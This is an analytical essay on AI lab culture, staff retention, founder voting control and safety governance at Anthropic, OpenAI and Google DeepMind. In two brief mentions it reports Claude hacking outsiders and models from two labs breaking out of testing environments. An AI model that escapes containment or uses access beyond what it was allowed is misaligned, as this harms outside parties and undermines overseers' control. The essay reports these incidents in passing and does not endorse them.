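Executives listened because the researchers were scarce, but culture may explain what the researchers asked for. People who cared only about money would have used the same leverage to get a raise. That leverage may not last, because it depends on the researchers being irreplaceable. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI development tasks. If AI systems take over most of the research, threats to resign will frighten executives less, even if researchers are still brave enough to make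 them.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google has a longer record of staff protest than either company. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out weapons. DeepMind's founders had reportedly sought a similar promise when they sold the company to Google in 2014.

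In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, despite a 2024 letter from about 200 DeepMind employees. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI.

Fewer people signed the 2024 letter than the 2018 letter against Project Maven. Between the two, Google had laid off thousands of staff, and the war in Ukraine had changed many people's minds about military technology. Google also wanted government contracts that its competitors were pursuing. These seem likelier explanations for Google's different response in 2024 than a sudden decline in candour. Employees could object in both years, and Google's response depended largely on what it would lose by agreeing with them.

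### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns on AI safety, published nine examples of Anthropic being less cautious than it claims to be. Amodei replied at length, a few weeks before the company's stock-market listing. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange and summarises Amodei's answers roughly as follows.

| Calvin's examples | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; heavy spending on speeding up AI research; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business that predates his call for the industry to pace itself |
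| The new RSP without unilateral commitments to slow or stop; a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules for models used inside the company | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that blamed a misconfiguration when Claude hacked outsiders; the comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill overriding parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

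Amodei gave his own list of choices that had lost Anthropic money or political favour. The company had supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and he said it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models after worrying trial results, and had blocked what may have been attempts to misuse them for weapons. He also cited the delayed release of the model Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon, support for export controls, the refusal to sell to companies based in China, detailed safety reports, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

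Amodei argued that much of what Calvin criticised followed from Anthropic's long-standing strategy, the "race to the top". On this theory, a frontier company that builds AI responsibly pressures others to do the same, but loses that influence if it falls behind. His reply was fairly candid, admitting mistakes and saying that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism almost daily.

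Costly choices are better evidence than statements of values, because a company that cared only about profit would make fewer of them. But a company can have other reasons for making them. Strong biological safeguards also protect Anthropic from being blamed for an attack, and a reputation for safety helps it recruit and sell to cautious businesses. Mowshowitz doesn't regard Amodei's examples as schemes, but he thinks other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of them, in ways the public can't always see.

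Lists like these also can't show how often a company chooses safety. If Anthropic made 60 decisions in a year in which safety and commercial advantage conflicted, Amodei could cite nine good examples even if the company had chosen safety only 15% of the time, and Calvin could cite nine bad ones even if it had done so 85% of the time. For a fairer test, researchers would specify the important decisions before anyone knew how they turned out, include those that never became public, and apply the same criteria to OpenAI and Google.

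Even a complete list would be weak evidence about culture unless it recorded who objected and when. The delay of Mythos might have begun with a junior engineer's warning, or with a decision by Amodei that nobody else had requested. Only the engineer's warning would support the claim that open argument makes the company safer. SB 53 also makes the lists harder to tally, because Amodei's includes Anthropic's support for it, while Calvin's includes a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

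### Trust that helps a lab stop, and loyalty that helps it race

Founders who value trust can argue that safety warnings are usually hunches, with little time to check them. In a lab full of rivals, a chief executive who hears that a model is dangerous must first consider who would benefit from a delay. The product team may suspect the safety team of trying to gain power, and spend a week looking for faults in its evidence. Where people assume good faith, the chief executive can stop the launch that afternoon and argue about the details later. Engineers also have less reason to wait for conclusive proof before raising a concern, since nobody will treat a false alarm as a political move.

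The quarrel between OpenAI's directors and Altman in 2023 suggests that a lab can handle a serious concern very badly when trust has gone. Research on team training offers some support, as Kroll and colleagues note that training can improve safety when it helps people overcome hierarchy and form a shared picture of what is happening. But trust isn't always necessary. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments, and both paused some evaluations, MPR News reported. A visible accident can make even a divided company stop, so trust probably matters more when the only evidence is a worrying test result.

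Critics can answer that trust within a lab often comes with distrust of everyone outside it. People who admire their colleagues can easily believe that the world will be safer if their own lab builds advanced AI first, and they then see every competitor as a reason to hurry. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. This can happen even if nobody suppresses their doubts, as people do in groupthink. Everyone may be sincere and openly discuss the dangers of the technology while they build it.

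The argument for staying in the race has some merit. Suppose a lab's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if they build the most powerful AI first and 15% if a rival does, and that staying in the race gives them a 40% chance of being first. By their estimate, staying cuts the risk from 15% to 13%. But if their presence makes everyone hurry, and this adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, staying raises it from 15% to 16%. Amodei would reply that a responsible leader also makes its rivals more careful, which could cancel or even outweigh the extra three points.

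The decision depends on how much safer the lab is than its rivals and on how its presence changes their behaviour. Nobody has measured either, and loyal employees are poorly placed to estimate them. They see their colleagues' good intentions at first hand but know about their rivals' mostly from rumour and, at Anthropic, from founders who left one of those rivals. If staff at several labs each believe theirs is the safest, most of them must be wrong.

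The argument for trust is most convincing when a lab postpones one model but stays in the race, as with the delay of Mythos. Loyalty is more likely to distort the decision whether to race at all. Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon largely agreed about the danger, but only Coxon left.

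## Whether culture helps labs recruit and keep staff

Coxon was one of relatively few researchers to leave Anthropic. The company's leaders think people like working there because colleagues trust each other and don't play politics, and some outsiders agree. The venture capital firm SignalFire wrote in its annual report on tech hiring that Anthropic's edge over richer companies was a "unique culture" with real autonomy and "no title politics" (SignalFire, 2025). The firm has since estimated that candidates accept 95% of Anthropic's job offers.

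That acceptance rate is weak evidence, because a company that questions every candidate about their values has probably lost or rejected most of the unenthusiastic ones before it makes an offer. Data on departures are more useful. If culture helps keep people, a lab with a good culture should lose a smaller share of its staff each year than labs that pay about as well. People leaving other labs would be likely to complain of infighting or stifled argument, and some would accept less money to get away from it. The lab with the good culture should also keep its lower departure rate if its share price falls.

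### Two sets of figures

SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It took these figures from LinkedIn profiles, which people may not keep up to date. SignalFire also invests in young AI companies and helps them recruit, so it has some reason to prefer explanations for retention that they can copy, such as Anthropic's job titles, over ones they can't, such as its share price.

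Anthropic's 80% covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to Jackson. This was a small group, as Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic's headcount rose from 85 to 300 in a single year, probably 2023. If the group had about 100 people, the lead over DeepMind amounts to two employees. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is less likely to be due to chance. Meta's 64% covers the whole company, not just its AI researchers, and Meta laid off about 21,000 people in 2022 and 2023, so some departures were involuntary.

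*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a newer analysis that Zeki Data, a British data company, produced in August 2026. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, interns and non-technical staff, and it may have missed technical staff who leave little trace online.

Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a company hires divided by the number who leave in the same period. In 2025 the ratio was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. At Google DeepMind it fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026, though that quarter hadn't ended when Zeki compiled its data.

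### Correcting for growth

Anthropic's ratio of hires to departures is almost four times OpenAI's, but part of the gap comes from growth rather than retention. If two companies with 1,000 employees each lose 100 people a year, their employees are equally likely to leave. But if one is growing by 150% a year, it has to hire 1,600 people, and its ratio is 16 to 1. If the other is growing by 20%, it hires 300, and its ratio is 3 to 1.

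The exit rate follows from the ratio and the growth rate. Suppose a company starts the year with *N* people, *L* people leave, and it hires *R* people for each one who leaves. Its headcount then rises by *RL* − *L*. If the company grows by a fraction *g*, that rise is also *gN*, so the share of staff who leave, *L*/*N*, is *g*/(*R* − 1).

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Dividing these growth rates by the labs' ratios of 21 and 4.7 gives yearly exit rates of about 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. OpenAI's exit rate is therefore about three times Anthropic's, although the ratios differ fourfold.

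This result is rough because the ratios are for 2025 and the growth rates are averages since 2022. If Anthropic had grown by 200% in 2025 and OpenAI by 60%, the exit rates would be about 10% and 13%, and most of the gap would disappear. Dividing the number of leavers by each company's average headcount over the year, instead of its headcount at the start, also changes the result, giving rates of about 4% and 14%.

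SignalFire's figures are a useful check because it followed the same people for two years, which avoids the distortion from growth. Anthropic lost 20% of them over two years, or about 11% a year, while OpenAI lost 33%, or about 18% a year. So Anthropic probably does keep people better than OpenAI, though perhaps by less than a factor of three.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Equivalent yearly exit rate | Hires per leaver (Zeki) | Yearly growth (Zeki) | Exit rate from Zeki's figures |
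|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 | 152% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 | 27% | unclear |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 | 97% | 21% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 | not reported | unclear |

The formula gives DeepMind an exit rate of 27%, which is almost certainly too high. It uses an average growth rate that includes years when DeepMind hired a dozen people for each one who left, and the lab must be growing more slowly now. If it is growing by 10% a year, its exit rate is also about 10%, which would be unremarkable. A ratio of two hires to each departure could mean that many staff are leaving or that the lab has nearly stopped expanding.

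Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 named authors of the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left. That sounds like a collapse. But the paper came out in 2021, and losing 13 people in five years works out at about 11% a year, the same as Anthropic in SignalFire's data. (Several of them went this summer, so the recent rate is worse.)

Growth also explains Anthropic's short median tenure, which makes the company look bad. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that the median employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). A company growing by 152% a year doubles roughly every nine months, so half its staff would have been there for less time than that even if nobody had ever left.

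A low exit rate is less impressive when so many staff are recent arrivals, though. Few of them have had time to become disillusioned, and those who are disillusioned may be waiting for their first shares to vest. Coxon left two months before that date, but most people would probably have waited.

### Where people go and what they say

People's own explanations for leaving are the most direct evidence of their motives. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people had recently left because rivals such as Meta and Microsoft were offering a lot of cash, and because OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before a stock-market listing. They also cited sinking morale and frustration within Google about its place in the AI race.

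A former DeepMind engineer added that those who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with tighter rules on publishing research. The staff's disappointment was partly about culture in Schein's sense, since they had learned to regard open-ended research as the lab's purpose. It was not about backstabbing, though, and a lab full of kind and humble people could have disappointed them in the same way.

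Where they went also casts doubt on the claim about culture. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If leavers mainly wanted a workplace without politics, Meta, which was offering enormous sums, would probably not have attracted almost as many as Anthropic. Others left to start companies. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded one now valued at $5.1 billion. In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-serving chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found another, and on the same afternoon Demis Hassabis announced he would give up day-to-day control of DeepMind.

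SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. It conceded that a fashionable start-up would naturally draw people from a larger, older lab, but did not report whether it had adjusted for size. If one lab has four times as many engineers as another and each engineer is equally likely to switch, four people will move to the smaller lab for every one who moves the other way. A lab that is hiring quickly also has more jobs to offer. These effects could account for much of both ratios, though probably not all of an eightfold difference.

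Axios found that researchers who change labs give reasons besides money, including computing power, a say in what the lab builds and the freedom to follow their preferred technical approach. Some also think their bargaining power will shrink as AI does more of the work of building AI, so they want to get rich soon. A recruiter described the motive as partly money and partly "some ego about changing the world". If that motive is common, low-ego labs are recruiting from a field where ego is one of the main reasons people change jobs.

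Some people join a lab for what it could accomplish, rather than for pay or for how its staff treat one another. Ivan Vendrov, who joined Anthropic in 2022, was leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI until one of Anthropic's co-founders told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder. "In retrospect, that was the moment I decided to join," Vendrov writes. He found the co-founder smart and funny, but the thought of being close to power won him over. Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, had complained about how little priority safety got at OpenAI.

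People seldom know exactly why they changed jobs, and few would announce that they did it for the money or because of a feud.

### Rival explanations

Pay can explain a lot of Anthropic's record, since its staff were not badly paid even though the company refused to match Meta's offers. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Hale (2026) put the cost at more than $100,000 per person per month in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

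Employees who leave lose any shares that haven't vested. Suppose an engineer received $1 million in Anthropic shares in March 2025, vesting evenly over four years. At the listing price in November 2026, leaving a year early would have cost her about $5.5 million. OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, along with $20 million or more in extra equity, to stop them joining Ilya Sutskever's start-up (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Anthropic's rising share price also gave staff a reason to stay, without any negotiation. OpenAI's shares rose too, but the company was already worth $300 billion in March 2025, about five times as much as Anthropic, so its shares had less room to grow.

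Money alone doesn't explain why staff stay or leave. Axios reported that several researchers whom Meta recruited at great expense soon left, some for OpenAI. In SignalFire's data, DeepMind kept 78% of its staff for two years, though they had no shares in a fast-rising private company.

Nolan reported in 2025 that DeepMind was also enforcing agreements that barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full pay. These agreements make leaving less attractive, and someone waiting out the ban may still list DeepMind as their employer on LinkedIn. A high retention rate can therefore reflect such restrictions as well as contentment.

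A successful product also attracts engineers, who like to work on things they use, and SignalFire mentions Claude's popularity with developers as a possible reason for Anthropic's lead. But OpenAI had the industry's most successful product and still lost a third of its recruits within two years. Success may even encourage early employees to leave, by making them rich enough to do so and attractive to investors. Mira Murati had recruited about 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her own company.

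Access to chips and freedom to publish explain Anthropic's lead less convincingly. xAI built some of the largest computing clusters in the world but still lost all of Musk's co-founders. Researchers who leave DeepMind because they can't publish gain little by moving to another commercial lab that guards its methods, so DeepMind's publishing restrictions may explain why they left but not why so many chose Anthropic.

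The age and experience of staff also affect the exit rate, because people early in their careers tend to change jobs more often. Junior employees made up 21% of Anthropic's technical departments in early 2025 and 14% by October 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). This decline could lower the exit rate a little without any change in how colleagues behave.

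Anthropic's retention may partly reflect whom it hires. Amodei prefers low-ego team players, who may be slow to leave any employer. If so, a rival that copied Anthropic's open debates and fortnightly talks without changing whom it hired would improve its retention less than it hoped.

DeepMind's recent history is probably the best evidence that a lab's culture matters. Google owned it throughout, and it kept access to Google's money and chips, but the work changed and staff say they noticed. However, rival labs were also raising their offers in those years, and staff describe a change in the lab's purpose rather than an increase in internal politics.

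### Since the listing

Compton (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* that Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion in equity on the day the shares began trading. The same day, Palazzolo asked whether many of them would leave, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Two weeks of trading is too short a period to tell, and neither Anthropic nor Zeki has published exit figures for it.

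The anecdotes include departures from Anthropic's Claude Code team. The team lost three prominent members within two weeks shortly before the company's listing, and one of them, product head Cat Wu, joined OpenAI, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the team, has also announced his departure. Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) repeated a rumour that he was also joining OpenAI.

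At an annual exit rate of 7%, a company with 5,300 employees would lose about seven people every week, so a handful of departures is not evidence about the company as a whole. Several well-known people leaving one successful team at around the same time is more unusual, but it may have a local cause, such as a change of manager or one colleague persuading another.

Anthropic's share price may prove more informative. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that within a week of the listing, the price had fallen below the $83 at which the company sold its shares. If it stays low, thousands of people who joined in 2026, when the shares were already expensive, will have less financial reason to remain, and the company will learn how many stay for other reasons. Anthropic told investors in its filing that it was "highly dependent" on its co-founders,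 senior managers and key technical employees, though companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Separating culture from money

Comparing labs can't isolate the effect of culture, because labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in their shares, products, age and history. Comparisons within a single lab would be much better.

One could measure the effect of money by comparing people hired just before a jump in Anthropic's valuation with people hired just after it. The two groups would have similar jobs, colleagues and leaders, but the earlier hires' equity would have gained much more value. If both groups left at about the same rate, money would be a poor explanation for why people stay.

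Researchers could measure the effect of culture by comparing teams within one lab, which have the same share price and publication rules. Edmondson found large differences in psychological safety between teams at one manufacturer, and a lab with 5,000 employees surely has some teams where people argue freely and others where they don't. Researchers would ask every team about candour and internal politics, then count who left over the next two years, allowing for seniority, the date of each person's share grant and the team's supply of chips. They should also count moves between teams, since an unhappy engineer with valuable unvested shares will often switch teams before leaving the company.

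An exciting project alone might make a team both happier and more stable. To separate this effect from that of culture, labs could study teams that got a new manager because the old one fell ill or moved abroad, since the project would stay the same while the way people worked together might change. To study recruitment, labs could ask candidates who had offers from two companies how much money they gave up by choosing one. Anthropic already surveys its staff and knows who has left, so if its surveys record people's teams, it may have most of the data it needs to compare teams.

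## Whether the founders' norms last as a lab grows

Founders set a lab's first norms when they know every employee by name. A few years later, most of the staff have never argued with a founder, and many have managers who learned their habits at Google or Meta. Whether the original norms survive depends partly on how strongly a company's early choices shape its later development. Stanford researchers spent about a decade studying that question in Silicon Valley companies, long before today's AI labs existed.

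### Five employment blueprints

James Baron and Michael Hannan started the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies in 1994. They recruited technology companies that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. Their researchers asked a founder of each company what "organizational model or blueprint" they had started with, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present.

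*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) describes three dimensions on which the founders' answers differed. Attachment is the reason people stay, which could be interesting work, money or a sense of belonging that the researchers called love. Control is what keeps the work on track, which could be colleagues' expectations of one another, professional standards, formal procedures or a boss who checks everything. Selection is what a company looks for in recruits, such as skills it needs now, long-term potential or fit with the people already there.

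These options allow 36 combinations, but more than half of the 156 founders interviewed described one of just five.

| Blueprint | Why people stay | What keeps work on track | Who gets hired | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Peers | People with the right skills | 31% |
| Star | Interesting work | Professional standards | People with potential | 8% |
| Commitment | Belonging | Peers | People who fit | 7% |
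| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Formal procedures | People with the right skills | 5% |
| Autocracy | Money | Direct supervision | People with the right skills | 3% |
| Some other mixture | Varies | Varies | Varies | 45% |

Anthropic's founders describe something close to the commitment blueprint, with a culture interview for every candidate, a shared mission and colleagues who correct one another in open channels. But the company also hires for rare skills and pays in shares that have made many employees rich, so the Stanford researchers might have classed it as a mixture of blueprints. *Reflections on OpenAI* describes a company where researchers follow their own ideas and "code wins", which sounds more like the engineering or star blueprint.

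Founders' first ideas had lasting effects. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), a study of 100 of the companies, found that a founder's model helped predict which personnel policies the company later adopted, when it adopted them and how soon it hired a full-time personnel manager. Later work by the project found that founders' original ideas also predicted how much administration a company had by the time of the interviews, but the current chief executive's ideas did not.

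The blueprints were less durable. About 60% of the companies were still in the same category when the researchers interviewed their chief executives, but nearly half had changed on at least one dimension. (A company could change and still count as a mixture.) Of the 49 companies founded on the engineering blueprint, 12 had become bureaucracies. Of the 11 founded on the commitment blueprint, seven had kept it and four had become mixtures.

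### What a change of blueprint did

Hannan and colleagues followed the companies until June 2001 to see which ones failed, meaning that they closed, disappeared or sold themselves because they had no hope of recovery. They had full information on 154 companies, 28 of which failed. They also tracked the market value of 42 companies that went public after the interviews. The estimates below compare companies that had changed their blueprint, hired a chief executive from outside, or both, with companies that had done neither, adjusting for industry, revenue and market conditions.

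| What had changed | Companies | Effect on the risk of failure | Effect on monthly growth in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 33 | 1.18 (3.3 times the risk) | −0.05 |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | −0.12 (0.9 times, not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Both | 42 | 1.13 (3.1 times the risk) | −0.03 |

The failure estimates are natural logarithms, so an estimate of 1.18 means about 3.3 (e^1.18) times the risk. The estimate of −0.05 for market value means that the value of a company with a new blueprint grew about 5% less each month. Hannan and colleagues calculate that after three years a company that kept its blueprint would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical one that changed it. That is probably too high, because in their equation a gap in value also shrinks by about 2% a month. Allowing for this brings the figure down to about 3.6.

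According to the paper's abstract, an outside chief executive slowed growth in market value without much affecting the risk of failure, and Rigoglioso (2007) repeats this in a summary for Stanford. The table supports only the part about failure. Growth was significantly slower where the blueprint had also changed, but the estimated effect on growth of an outside chief executive alone is close to zero, as reported in the paper's results section.

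All of these numbers are imprecise because there were so few failures. The 95% margin of error around the threefold risk runs from about 1.2 to about 9 times the normal risk. For an outside chief executive, it runs from a sixth of the normal risk to almost five times. So the study is fair evidence that changing a blueprint is dangerous, but it can't establish that changing the chief executive is safer.

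None of the companies founded on commitment failed, and they reached the stock market at about three times the rate of engineering companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* notes that this surprised people, who associated the commitment model with large companies in stable industries. But there were only 11 such companies. If each had faced the average 18% risk of failing, there would still have been about a one-in-nine chance that all 11 survived. After listing, they grew in value no faster than engineering companies, and the star companies did best.

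A company in trouble may change how it manages people and then fail because of the trouble rather than the change. This explanation is more plausible because, as Hannan told Rigoglioso, such changes were often a way to cut costs, particularly when money was short and investors were pressing. The researchers tried to rule it out. They measured blueprints before the failures and controlled for industry, revenue and age, and they found nothing else that significantly predicted which companies would change. They concede that they may have missed something.

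The study also relied on founders' memories of their thinking up to ten years earlier, and it covered one region during the dot-com boom and the start of the bust. It recorded leaders' ideas, so a company could count as unchanged even if its staff no longer followed them. It did not measure candour or safety, so a company that kept its blueprint and made its investors rich could still have been reckless throughout.

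Hannan said that bureaucratic and autocratic models "work better" as a company gets larger, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. This is awkward for an AI lab that began as a close-knit group, because once it has thousands of employees it probably needs formal procedures and an independent authority like the one the Columbia investigators recommended. If Hannan is right, introducing them will harm the lab, and some employees will see a sensible release procedure as a betrayal of the lab they joined.

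### From 40 people to 5,000

About 40 people worked in Anthropic's office when Ivan Vendrov joined in late 2022, though the whole company may have been twice that size. Fortune reported that Anthropic had 2,500 employees in February 2026, and Nolan put the number at more than 5,000 by November. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to over 3,000 in the year to mid-2025.

In a group of 40 people, everyone can know everyone else and see how a founder takes criticism. Such a group contains only 780 pairs of people, compared with about 12.5 million in a group of 5,000. Amodei would have needed 20 hours to spend half an hour alone with each of the 40 employees in the old office, and would now need 2,500 hours, more than a working year, to do the same with 5,000. Business Chief's *Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying of running a company of 2,500, "It's very difficult to get involved in every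 single detail."

Most employees therefore have to learn the founders' norms from managers, documents and colleagues. Growing from 40 to 5,000 people takes about seven doublings. Suppose all 40 original staff follow a norm, and at each doubling every newcomer learns from one existing colleague chosen at random. If newcomers pick up the norm nine times in ten when that colleague follows it, and never otherwise, about 70% of the staff would follow it by the end. If they pick it up only seven times in ten, 32% would. A norm can fade this way even if nobody rejects it.

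Amodei's fortnightly talks should slow the fading of the founders' norms, because newcomers who hear from a founder don't have to learn them entirely from colleagues. Those colleagues may well be new too, since at least half of the people at Anthropic in November had not been there in February. But a talk can't show people that it is safe to speak up, because they judge that mainly by what happens on their own team.

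Fast growth has changed OpenAI. After a year, Calvin French-Owen had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. He writes in *Reflections on OpenAI* that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including reporting lines, hiring and the way the company communicates. Some teams were sprinting all the time while others kept a steady pace. He compares the early OpenAI to Los Alamos because it was a group of scientists doing cutting-edge research. That group then happened to produce a hugely popular consumer app. He thought that the longer people had been there, the more they still saw it as a research lab or a "non-profit for good".

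New arrivals at OpenAI brought norms from their old employers. French-Owen says that many engineers came from Meta and that OpenAI had come to resemble early Meta, even building its own copy of one of Meta's data systems. People who rebuild their old employer's software presumably also bring its habits of arguing, taking credit and dealing with bosses. French-Owen generally favoured hiring senior leaders from outside, because he thought the company benefited from new influences. Safety could benefit too, since a manager from aviation or nuclear power might be less impressed by friendly colleagues and more insistent on written procedures.

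Secrecy makes shared norms harder to maintain. In an extreme case, if a lab of 5,000 divided its staff into 100 teams of 50 and let nobody see another team's work, only about 122,500 pairs of colleagues, or 1% of all pairs, could check each other's work. No lab is known to be this closed, but labs are most likely to isolate their most dangerous projects, so the people on those projects will have the fewest chances to see how everyone else handles a mistake.

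### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Demis Hassabis led DeepMind for about sixteen years, but the lab still turned from open-ended research to products. After ChatGPT appeared, Google needed to catch up, and DeepMind increasingly organised itself around Gemini, Google's family of AI models and products. In the year to July 2026, DeepMind reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors, some to Gemini and others to areas such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Nolan.

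In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing, with a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish studies that might help competitors or expose weaknesses in a product. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field.

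Studies that expose a product's weaknesses hurt sales, but outsiders need them to judge whether the product is safe. The publication rules don't prove that researchers had become less candid with one another, because a lab can discuss a flaw freely in private and still delay telling outsiders. However, scientists who write only for colleagues lose criticism from readers who are independent of their employer, and internal discussion can't replace it.

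In the Stanford project's terms, DeepMind had something like a star blueprint, which attracts people with interesting work and relies on professional standards to guide them. The turn to products weakened both. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees may resent such a change more when it comes from the leaders who made the original promises, since people expect a new boss to do things differently. Their evidence is a small difference in the growth figures (−0.05 against −0.03), and their failure figures show almost no difference. The low morale at DeepMind is consistent with such resentment, but rivals' pay offers were also drawing staff away. DeepMind also belongs to Google, so it can't fail in the way an independent start-up can.

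When Hassabis stepped back in August 2026 to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, he handed operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer. Kavukcuoglu already worked at DeepMind, so his promotion is little evidence of what happens when an outsider replaces a founder. The turn to products and the publishing rules both came while Hassabis was in charge, so his stepping back can't explain them. A founder who stays may be unable to protect the original norms from a parent company's needs, or may decide that the norms should change.

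### What founder control can protect

Anthropic has no parent company, but it now has public shareholders. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on June 1, 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*), and its shares began trading on November 19. Until then, its seven founders had no extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Together they own only about a tenth of the company, so outside investors could have outvoted them.

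They solved this by giving their joint holding company a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and pays them nothing. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock can't dilute that 50.1%. An investor who wanted Anthropic to release models faster could buy every public share and still lose the vote.

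The founders' ability to get along now has legal consequences. According to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven can decide how the special share votes. If no majority agrees, for example because they split three to three with one abstaining, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. A quarrel could therefore let outside investors decide, though the arrangement was meant to limit their influence.

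Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can't profit from the company's success, elects a majority of the board. In principle those directors could dismiss Amodei, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of share, which Anthropic says will vote only on limited matters. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision, whereas Anthropic's staff and founders may be able to overrule their board with a vote. That would protect the company from a foolish board, but it would also weaken an independent check on people the staff admire.

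Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be good at judging whether executives are honest with them, but they would find it harder to judge whether a test of a new model was too easy unless someone inside the company told them.

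The special share disappears if the number of the seven founders still in their joint company stays below three for 90 days. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving that company each year, the chance of fewer than three remaining after ten years would be about 10%. With a 10% yearly chance of leaving, it would be about 53%. Without the special share, the trust would still elect most of the board, but public shareholders would have much more say over everything else.

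Voting control lets Anthropic's founders keep making the decisions, but it doesn't oblige them to decide as they would have in 2021. They dropped the promise to pause training in February 2026, nine months before the company had any public shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes, but that didn't preserve its open question sessions with staff, because he himself grew tired of the leaks. Founder control does make it easier to assign responsibility, because if Anthropic becomes less careful, its founders can't truthfully say that shareholders outvoted them.

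Control over votes also can't remove the other pressures of a listing. Employees can now see what their shares are worth every day, and a delayed model may cost each of them money the same day. A low share price makes it harder to recruit and to pay for chips. Customers can leave regardless of what the founders think. Even before the listing, Amodei had admitted that the company struggled to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

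### Former employees and the company disagree

Hours before trading began, Daniela Amodei told an audience at the Nasdaq exchange that Anthropic was "an unusual company", largely because it put safety first. But three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. "We remain true to our vision", the spokesperson said, to build systems that put "safety and humans at the center". This reply is about the company's aim, whereas the former employees were talking about how its people and habits had changed. A company can pursue the same aim with staff who care about it less.

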